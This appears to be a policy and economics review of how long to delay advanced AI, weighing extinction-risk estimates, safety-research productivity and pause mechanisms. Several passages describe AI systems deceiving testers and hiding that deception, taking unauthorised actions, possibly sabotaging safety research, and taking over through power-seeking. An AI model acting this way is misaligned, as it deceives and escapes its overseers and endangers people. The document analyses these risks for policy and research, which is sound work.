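| People alive today | Constant death rate of 0.75% | 11 years | 6% |
| People alive today | Death rate that starts at 0.75% and rises with age | 8 years | 8% |
| People alive today | Constant death rate of 2.5% | 8 months | 18.6% |

In this example, the factual inputs affect the best length of delay at least as much as the ethics does. Two longtermists who agree about everything except the background risk can differ by more than 40 years on how long to wait. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, switching from counting only present people to the total view adds about 21 years. A longtermist who puts the background risk at 1% a year should wait about as long as someone who cares only about people alive today and uses realistic death rates.

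The comparison is still slightly unfair, because a nuclear war or pandemic that ended humanity would also kill everyone alive today. Adding a 0.1% background risk to the realistic death rate shortens the best delay for present people only a little, to just under eight years, while adding a 1% risk shortens it to about three.

The speed of safety research also affects how far apart the two views are. With a 0.1% background risk and realistic death rates, if waiting halves the AI risk each year, the total view favours a delay of seven years and present people's interests favour four, a difference of only three years. If waiting cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the total view favours 79 years and present people's interests favour launching immediately.

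Binder also points out that publishing a safety technique can raise the overall risk, even though the technique makes every system safer. A government that fears for its own survival may act as if *h* were 1%, even if the danger to humanity as a whole is 0.1%. It would launch as soon as the AI risk fell below 8.7%, while humanity would do better to wait for 0.9%. Suppose the risk is 12% and somebody publishes a technique that halves it. The government now launches at 6%, when it might otherwise have waited and left time for further improvements.

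### Discounting

Neither formula discounts the future, but governments usually do. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) reports that American agencies use yearly discount rates from 2% to 7%. The usual reasons for discounting are that money could earn a return elsewhere and that people are impatient, though Parfit would not accept impatience as a reason to give later well-being less weight.

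Applying a 3% discount to the total view can lengthen or shorten the wait. With a background risk of 0.1% and a constant population, the best wait is 31 years if life after the launch is no better than life before it, five years if it is twice as good, and zero if it is ten times as good. As in Bostrom's calculations for people alive today, the effect reverses because discounting also makes people impatient for a better life. On the total view, that impatience becomes the stronger effect once life after the launch is about 1% better, a very small improvement for a technology that might cure most diseases.

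Someone who argues for a long delay on behalf of future generations can't also accept the discount rates that governments apply to roads and power stations, unless they think AI would hardly improve people's lives.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

AI might make people much richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction the extra wealth would justify. In his first model, a society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When the society switches the AI off, growth stops but people keep their gains.

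To compare money with survival, Jones uses the values that American policymakers place on reducing deadly risks. These make a year of life worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and reduces everyone's expected future by 1%. The society should therefore continue with AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

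How long that takes depends on how quickly people lose interest in consuming more. With "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises very slowly as people get richer, and the society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three.

Log utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. With a risk aversion of 2, extra consumption soon adds very little to well-being, so the society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 3, it stops after less than two and a half years and accepts a 2% chance.

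If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, all three societies should switch it off immediately. At that risk, stopping is worthwhile once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, and it is already worth six. Under log utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 40 years at a 1% yearly risk to zero at about 1.7%. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can currently distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one.

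The size of the future population and the discount rate both cancel out of this model, because everyone who ever lives shares equally in the higher consumption and in the danger. A person who cares about a thousand generations should therefore run the AI for as long as a person who cares about one. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, a delay loses only a little of the future, whereas in this model switching off the AI makes every later generation poorer.

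The answer depends on which present people decide. Jones notes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to accept the risk. By his formula, with a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, someone who consumes half the American average should want to run the AI for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction, while the average American should want it shut off today.

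### Longer lives

In a second model by Jones, society either adopts AI now, with a one-time, immediate chance that everyone dies, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and the death rate may also fall by half, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

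| Risk aversion | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth makes little difference to people who are fairly averse to risk. If adopting AI immediately made consumption infinite but had no medical benefit, the highest acceptable risk of dying from AI would be about 7% for a risk aversion of 2 and 3% for a risk aversion of 3. This is because a person can only enjoy so much in a year. Extra years of life avoid this limit, and a lower chance of dying from cancer can directly offset a higher chance of dying from AI. The promise of better medicine is therefore a much stronger argument for taking risks than the promise of wealth.

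Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, reducing the discount rate from 1% to slightly below zero lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% for a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change surprisingly raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

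This happens because Jones uses a version of the total view and holds the birth rate fixed. If fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future places enormous value on the extra people. The result is less extreme if the same number of people are born each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and the planner should accept up to a 50% risk.

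Like Bostrom's simplest model, this one leaves out the option of launching later. A planner who could wait 30 years and then launch at a 1% risk would get almost all the same enormous future with much less danger. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall, and apply calculations like his only afterward. His 91% is therefore a strong argument against giving up AI permanently but a weak one against a pause. He also treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. As he says, many people would disagree, and they should accept less risk.

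### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Houlden (2024) extends *‘The AI Dilemma’* with two changes to the first model. The economy grows by 2% a year when the AI is off, and society can pause before switching the AI on, to make it safer.

Ordinary economic growth weakens the case for taking risks with AI, because people will get richer without it. In the case where growth makes the most difference, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, it falls to zero, meaning that society should not use the AI at all.

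He then tests a six-month pause on an AI that would raise growth to 30% a year. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes people better off only if they keep gaining a good deal from extra consumption, and even then only if they discount the future very little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. At best it raises the value of the future by about 3%. In most of his other cases it causes a small loss, because people have to wait for the growth.

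Houlden originally found that a pause of any length was rarely worthwhile, though in some cases the best pause lasted five or even 13 years. In August 2025 he added a correction, because his program had searched for the best pause only near its starting point and had missed better answers further away. The corrected program finds worthwhile pauses for some of the values he tested. His original results on the best length are therefore a poor argument against pausing, and the error shows how easily a model of this kind can go wrong.

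### Caution without longtermism

A government doesn't need a theory about future generations to spend money on preventing its citizens' deaths. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

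American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. How much the country should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, half of which nobody can remove. It also assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

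Since those assumptions are guesses, Jones reruns the model ten million times with different ones. On average, the country should spend 8.1% of output. It should spend at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and nothing in the rest, where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. These figures ignore future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises spending in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5%. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of output, "straightforward to justify". That seems right if researchers can use the money well, which the model assumes but can't test.

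Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion for all catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They calculate from Ord's risk estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures that includes vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. It would cost up to $400 billion over the decade, and they expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low value for each life and a 7% discount rate, the benefit to Americans is $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to people already alive.

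Shulman and Thornley think this argument is better suited to politics than the longtermist one, which "overshoots". If losing the future would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should cut pensions and medical care, build sealed underground colonies and restrict any technology with the slightest existential risk. Voters would remove a government that did this. Shulman and Thornley would rather have longtermists campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, plus a few extras, such as refuges, that voters are willing to fund for the sake of the far future. They may underestimate voters. Many people who have never heard of longtermism would think it especially terrible for their own generation to be the last, and might pay more to prevent it than their own safety is worth to them.

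Their package allows at most $10 billion for AI and doesn't fund any delay. But the same method gives a rough answer for the opening example if we assume the catastrophe kills everyone. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points, which is worth $200,000 per person at $10 million a life. If AI would prevent every death, 0.75% of the population would die because of a year's delay, a loss worth $75,000 per person. The tenth year of waiting is still just worth it, but by the twelfth it isn't. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore support a delay of about a decade, or less if we also count lost economic growth.

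That is considerable caution, but far less than the total view recommends when the background risk is low. Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. This is plausible for vaccines and safety research, where the best measures are cheap, but less so for delay. In the opening example, a developer who launches after ten years takes a 7% risk, while one who waits 29 years takes less than 1%.

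### When you aren't sure which view is right

Few people are certain about population ethics. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that only present people count and a 10% chance that the total view is correct. They might treat this like any other uncertainty, multiplying each option's value under each view by the probability that the view is right, then adding the results for each option.

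The total view then largely determines the answer, even if it is very unlikely to be right. Eight billion people living for 1,400 years each would have about 10¹³ years of life between them, while Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future population is 10²⁴ lives. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the total view is right would put 10¹⁸ expected lives at stake. With a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait would then be almost exactly 29 years, about the same as if the other view were ignored.

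Many people find that hard to accept. The method assumes that the value of a life on one view can be compared with its value on the other, but neither view provides a way to make the comparison. The method also lets the view with the most at stake determine the decision, however unlikely that view is, just as a stranger's improbable claim does in Pascal's mugging.

In 2009, Bostrom suggested an alternative called the "moral parliament". Each view gets delegates in proportion to the probability that it is right, and the delegates bargain over what to do. To stop the majority from outvoting everyone else, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the decision, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. Delegates for a view with a tenth of the seats then have something to trade, but they can't take over by claiming that the stakes are astronomical.

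In the opening example, the delegates have plenty of room for a deal. The table assumes a 0.1% background risk and realistic death rates. For each view, it shows the result of each delay as a share of the best result possible under that view. These calculations are also new.

| Wait before launch | Total view | People alive today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| 8 years | 94% | 100% |
| 15 years | 98% | 97% |
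| 29 years | 100% | 78% |

Each side loses only 2% or 3% of what it could have had if the wait is 15 years, but present people lose more than a fifth if it is the full 29. Delegates could also trade across issues. Delegates for present people might accept a longer wait in return for a large programme of medical research, which would save some of the people who would otherwise die during the delay.

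The outcome of a moral parliament depends on which moral views have delegates and how the delegates bargain, so it doesn't produce a single correct answer. Some delegates may refuse to bargain, for example because they think nobody may impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. How far the delegates disagree also depends on the facts. With a background risk of 1% a year, the total view favours a delay of eight years and present people's interests favour three, so the delegates might agree quickly.

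## How large the risk is and whether more time lowers it

Most of the calculations so far have used two invented numbers, a starting risk of 20% and a cut of one tenth for each year of waiting. Published estimates of the starting risk range from far below 1% to near-certainty, and hardly anyone has published an estimate of how much each year of waiting would lower it.

### The range of estimates

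The most quoted survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, because about a quarter of respondents said 25% or more. A year earlier, the median was 5%.

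The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel made in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by then.

Some people close to the work give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Anthropic; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times Australia, includes one from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Others avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic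 researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

| Who | Event | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No date | 10% |
| Expert panel (median) | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
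| Expert panel (median) | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams (as reported) | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Almost certain |

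The figures near 10% describe different events, because the expert panel counted only deaths, and humanity might recover from those. Other surveys count much smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but $100 billion of damage was enough to count as catastrophic. The experts put only five of the 24 risks above 10% if people took practical precautions.

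### What a survey can show

The AI Impacts survey is good evidence that serious worry is common among people who publish AI research and predates this year's warnings from company staff. It is much weaker evidence about the risk itself, because people who build AI systems have no track record of predicting what AI will do to civilisation, and there are no past cases to check their predictions against. Hinton says of his own figure, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

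Wording can also change the answers a lot. The same researchers gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. Wording seemed to affect the risk question less, since pooling three versions of it gave almost the same mean.

Only 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to answer, referring to the previous round, which had a 15% response rate. The survey could also be biased the other way, because the leading companies now publish less and it probably reaches too few of their staff. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

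*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question the researchers had answered. The models' typical estimate of 10% was double the researchers' median in 2023. But the models learned from what people have written about AI, so their answers are not independent evidence and add little.

A risk estimate also doesn't settle how fast AI should be developed. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, but 72% wanted more safety research.

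### The argument for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares work from an argument, and polls play no part in it. In outline it goes like this:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the goals off the numbers.
2. Good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.
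3. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with no humans able to interfere.
4. AI won't stop at the human level, and a far more intelligent system would win a conflict.
5. The first failure would leave nobody to try again.

Few researchers dispute the first step, but the conclusion depends on all five. For all five to hold with 95% probability, each must be about 99% likely given the ones before it. The hardest step to be that sure of is that training would produce a system so indifferent to people that it would kill them all, without a smaller failure first alerting its developers.

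Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each of its six steps a probability. These ranged from 40% to 95% and multiplied to a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Reviewers then gave their own probabilities for the steps. Soares's total was above 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad's was 0.00002%. Yudkowsky has long objected that this method makes the total too low when there are many steps, because people seldom give any single step a probability close to 100%. That may be right, but it can't explain why people who used the same six steps reached totals that differ by more than a millionfold.

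### The argument that nobody has shown the danger

Thorstad sets out his reasons in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that power helps with nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. He separates three claims: that power would help an AI achieve its goals, that the AI will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks people who make that case mostly argue for the first.

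He makes a similar point about misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to fear it. He accepts that training can go wrong, as when an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But he finds no example that comes close to the extreme indifference to human life that a takeover requires, and many of the known examples come from very simple systems.

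The gap he identifies is real, but he is less convincing on why capable systems should be safer. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A system that intended to do it would have every reason to give the same reply. His paper also criticises particular arguments for danger, and their failure would not prove that AI is safe. A reader he persuades to give up a 75% estimate still needs another, and the paper doesn't supply one.

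### Where the two sides part

*Why They Disagree* suggests that the dispute about the size of the risk is mostly about how the world works. It used language models to break podcast guests' statements about AI, all from the Lex Fridman podcast, into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, it found 7,526 pairs of arguments that contradicted each other. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values.

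Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks people overstate the danger of AI, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. As is typical in this debate, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AIs could contain the damage when one fails.

The podcast guests were not a random sample of any group, and language models did the sorting. The study was also about how dangerous AI is, not how long to wait. Population ethics hardly affects estimates of the danger but can add decades to the recommended wait, so 11% probably understates how much values contribute to the dispute about delay.

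### What a month of safety research buys

Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. It can't be measured the way a drug's effect can, by comparing deaths among patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. An existential catastrophe has never happened, and nobody could study one afterwards.

Researchers can measure proxies for the risk, such as how often a model deceives its testers, but it is hard to estimate the risk from them. A method that removes 90% of the deception testers observe might remove 90% of the danger, or almost none of it if the remaining tenth comes from the systems that are best at hiding their deception.

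The number in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is therefore based on other people's judgement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. It supposes, "for the sake of example", that this period would last 18 months at full speed with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a good system of risk limits could cut the chance to about 40% without losing the lead to China. The forecasters say they are highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan notes that other starting estimates are lower, including a 2022 figure of 25% by 2100 from the group Samotsvety Forecasting.

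Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the result of a 12-month pause during which safety research continues at its usual level. On that reading, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, which comes to 64% in a year, whereas the opening example assumed 10%.

The table shows how much this matters by giving newly calculated best waits for a single launch. The figures for the total view use Binder's formula with a 0.1% background risk, and those for people alive today use Bostrom's formula with realistic death rates.

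| Yearly cut in remaining risk | Total view, risk starts at 10% | Total view, risk starts at 75% | People alive today, risk starts at 10% | People alive today, risk starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 210 years | None | 22 years |
| 10% | 22 years | 42 years | 3.5 years | 18 years |
| 64% | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |

When safety research is fast, the two moral views imply waits of more similar length, and so do very different estimates of the danger. At the rate Gan's reading implies, every wait in the table is between two and a half and six and a half years. The speed of safety research may do more than the size of the risk to determine how long a pause should last, although the size of the risk gets most of the public attention.

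### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Regulators would like to promise that the danger will never exceed some monthly limit and that development will not fall so far behind that a rival takes the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both without knowing how productive safety research is.

His model has a single developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. At full speed the shares are 45%, 5% and 50%. If *F* is the system's capability, *Ḟ* the speed at which it rises and *S* the stock of safety knowledge, the monthly danger is

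[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × exp(−*S*).

The first term in the brackets is the state risk of having such a system in use, and the second is the step risk of moving to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. At full speed, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, because by then AI is speeding up its own development.

The risk ceiling is about 5% a month for three companies together. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet that ceiling, even if its capabilities stopped advancing. Reducing the risk that much takes almost six halvings. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months. Devoting 20 times as much computing power to safety makes learning less than three times as fast. The rival would need about a year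 to catch up, which gives the developer 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research were only half as productive, the developer would need more than 34 months, and no rule would let it both meet the risk ceiling and finish within the 30 months.

Gan then finds a policy that can keep them. For a year, the developer leaves its system as it is and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its stock of chips grows fourfold during that year, so what used to be half of its computing power is now an eighth. It can then use that eighth to repeat the original 18 months of development at the original speed, and keep the other seven eighths on safety research.

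| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out (Gan's fitted value = 1) | Can the regulator promise both? | Five-year services customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | Not applicable |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario. The loss is only 13%, even though customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years, because AI services are worth much more in the later years.

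All of these results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan works out research productivity from the project's 40% estimate, which assumed that companies would also withdraw misbehaving systems and choose safer designs, so research may account for only part of the reduction in risk. If the forecasters had estimated 60% instead, then by Gan's formulas, with the same ceiling, the developer would need at least 31 months and the two promises would be incompatible. The full-speed risk matters less to whether the promises are compatible, because if it is lower, Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion and the productivity the regulator needs stays the same.

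A monthly limit can also allow more risk than it appears to. If the risk stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The AI Futures Project admits that its own example, about 1% a month for each company, is enormous compared with the American aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk, because the world spends longer with each dangerous system. In Gan's scenario, a one-year delay caused by limits on how companies use their chips would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the developer would resume with more chips and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that a sudden jump in capability is no more dangerous than a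 gradual rise to the same level, which many people who worry about pauses would deny.

### Early work and late work

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AIs can help with the research. Bostrom likewise expects safety work to progress fastest once the system is nearly ready to launch. Gan's scenario mostly favours starting early.

He calculates the value of waiting another month by multiplying the danger still ahead by the share of it that a month's research would remove, then subtracting the danger the current system poses during that month. At the start, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current system is fairly harmless, so waiting a month lowers the total risk a lot. By month 16, the current system is so dangerous, and so little of the danger still lies ahead, that pausing with the usual amount of safety research raises the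 total risk.

A year-long pause at the start, with capability research switched to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting to pause is clearly better only if research both becomes more productive as systems improve and produces early discoveries that stop working on later systems. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is just after month nine, but this leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once. Pausing early therefore looks like the safer choice, unless research on near-final systems is many times more productive, which is roughly what Bostrom expects.

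Some of the benefit requires no delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that takes extra computing power for safety from its customers while capability advances on schedule. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the 18 months, with safety work taking more of their share early on. A starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and a starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Also cutting capability research, on the same budget, lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

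This is a good reason to ask for more safety research before asking for a pause. The research doesn't replace a pause, because it still leaves a 51% risk, far above the 15% after a year's pause in the same scenario, though customers lose much more under the pause. Whether the computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research also depends on the developer's finances. If most of the developer's computing power would not go to customers even after development ends, taking it from capability research is the smaller sacrifice.

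### What happened in 2026

This year's evidence on whether more time lowers the risk is mixed. In August Anthropic reported on alignment research that AI systems had carried out. If that work holds up, safety research no longer depends on a few hundred specialists, and a month of research could achieve far more than it did in 2023. Amodei makes a similar argument for using a slowdown to do safety work.

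AI systems that help with safety research also speed up capability research, so safety research will catch up only if developers assign enough of these systems to it and people can check the results. The AI Futures Project worries that a capable but misaligned AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

Developers also reported in 2026 that their systems had taken unauthorised actions and that monitoring was becoming harder. Some of these incidents led to pauses. The incidents show that existing safeguards failed on existing systems, which is a bad sign for stronger ones. They also weaken Thorstad's appeal to models' answers to moral questions, since a system can explain a rule correctly and still break it. However, none of the incidents came close to humanity losing control, and researchers can study the ones that developers catch.

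On balance, this evidence suggests that more time helps when developers spend it on safety. It gives little reason to expect safety to catch up while capability advances at full speed. Both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But their slow scenario has much weaker AI in 2030, so the gap between 2% and 10% doesn't measure what a pause would achieve once powerful systems exist.

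### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

Nobody can measure the chance of an existential catastrophe directly, but several experiments would help:

- Researchers could take safety methods they developed on one model and apply them unchanged to the next two generations. If the methods keep working, the case for early research is strong. If they fail, a pause should come later.
- A developer could hold a model's capability fixed for six months while safety researchers work on it. Outside testers would count serious unauthorised actions before and after, using tests the model can't recognise. This would give a figure for safety productivity, though in incidents and not in catastrophes.
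- Developers could publish whether incidents build up with months of use or cluster around new training runs. Slowing down adds to the first kind of danger and leaves the second unchanged.
- Testers could give capable systems realistic chances to gain power at other people's expense and see whether they take them more often as they improve. A steady rise would count heavily against Thorstad, and a steady fall against Yudkowsky and Soares.

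All of these are weakest where they draw conclusions about large failures from small ones. It is hard to tell whether methods that reduce minor incidents reduce severe ones in the same proportion, because severe incidents are rare and a system that could take over might behave perfectly until it did.

A regulator could still act on incomplete results, because it needs only a lower bound on safety productivity. In Gan's scenario, evidence that raised this bound from half his fitted value to 0.69 would make it possible to keep two promises that could not otherwise both be kept. Raising it to 1 would cut the five-year loss to customers by more than two thirds.

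## Whether a slowdown can be carried out without making things worse

In practice, nobody controls when advanced AI is launched, though the calculations of how long it is best to wait assume that one developer can set the date. Bostrom warns that the ideal date may be impossible to achieve, or achievable only by methods that could make the timing much worse. He lists 14 ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause could become a permanent ban.

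### How a pause can backfire

If the most careful company stops, its customers could go to a competitor, which could use the revenue to reach the dangerous level first, with weaker safeguards. For the opening example, the table shows how high the chance of being overtaken would have to be to cancel the benefit of the pause.

| Length of pause | Rival's launch carries a 40% risk | Rival's launch carries an 80% risk |
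|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 3% |
| 10 years | 39% | 18% |

A one-year pause lowers the risk by only two percentage points, so even a small chance of losing the lead to a reckless rival outweighs the benefit. A developer that is safely two years ahead can pause for that year without running this risk, but one that is only two months ahead can't.

A slowdown can also push AI work into secrecy. A government might ban commercial development but exempt national security, which would push researchers and chips into military projects. Fewer outsiders could check that work, and more of it would go into weapons. Under an international ban, a government could cheat in secret, or accuse another of cheating and start a conflict. Secrecy is harder because AI work needs hardware. In his work on safety research, Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power, and that cloud providers can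 distinguish training a model from serving customers. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder.

Another problem is hardware overhang. Chips and better methods accumulate during a pause, and developers use them all at once when it ends. By Gan's formulas, development that would have taken 18 months takes about 11 after a one-year pause and six and a half after a two-year pause, if companies go back to spending half their computing power on capability research. People would have less time to notice problems and adapt. A regulator could prevent this by keeping limits in place after the pause. But to restore the original 18 months after a two-year pause, it would have to hold capability research to about 3% of computing power, which companies would strongly oppose. Limiting the supply of new chips during the pause would also help, but better methods are hard to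 limit.

Enforcing a slowdown has its own dangers. An agency that can inspect every data centre and stop any large computation has a great deal of power, and Bostrom fears a drift towards totalitarian government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites critics with a milder worry, that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

Finally, a pause can come too early. If nothing bad happens, people conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. Warnings that governments ignore can have the same effect, because each year without a catastrophe makes the people who gave them look foolish. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a version of pacing that partly avoids this problem. The government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe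 risks. A company would face incentives to move resources into safety work, or into spreading existing AI more widely, only if it crossed a threshold, so nobody would have to raise the alarm before then. But the scheme fails if the threshold is too high or if a company hides that it has crossed it.

How much these mechanisms matter depends on the length and scope of the pause. A company that delays one training run by a month needs no inspectors and leaves little time for chips to pile up, while a worldwide ban lasting decades could face nearly all of these problems.

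### Grace's reply

In 2022, few people who worried about AI were trying to slow it down, and many thought it was hopeless to try. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that they had dismissed the idea too quickly. She had no strong view on whether any particular measure was worthwhile, but she objected that the same people put enormous effort into overcoming the enormous difficulties of making AI safe, while treating the difficulties of slowing it down as a reason not to try.

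Her main evidence is that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have no explicit agreement to avoid human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, and she thinks both would make them more competitive, yet they barely pursue either. Even without deliberate restraint, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

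Grace also denies that coordination requires a world government. Researchers can refuse certain projects, funders can move their money, and companies can agree on conditions for stopping. She criticises the habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited, which makes a regulation seem worthless if it misses one dangerous project. A rule that delays nine projects out of ten may still provide more time.

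More ambitiously, she argues that people have no deep economic incentive to build a superintelligence that would probably kill them, since it would be useless to them. They would build it only by mistake. That is right, but the mistake is easy to make. A company that puts the danger at 5% when it is really 50% has a strong motive to continue, and so does one that expects a rival to build the system anyway.

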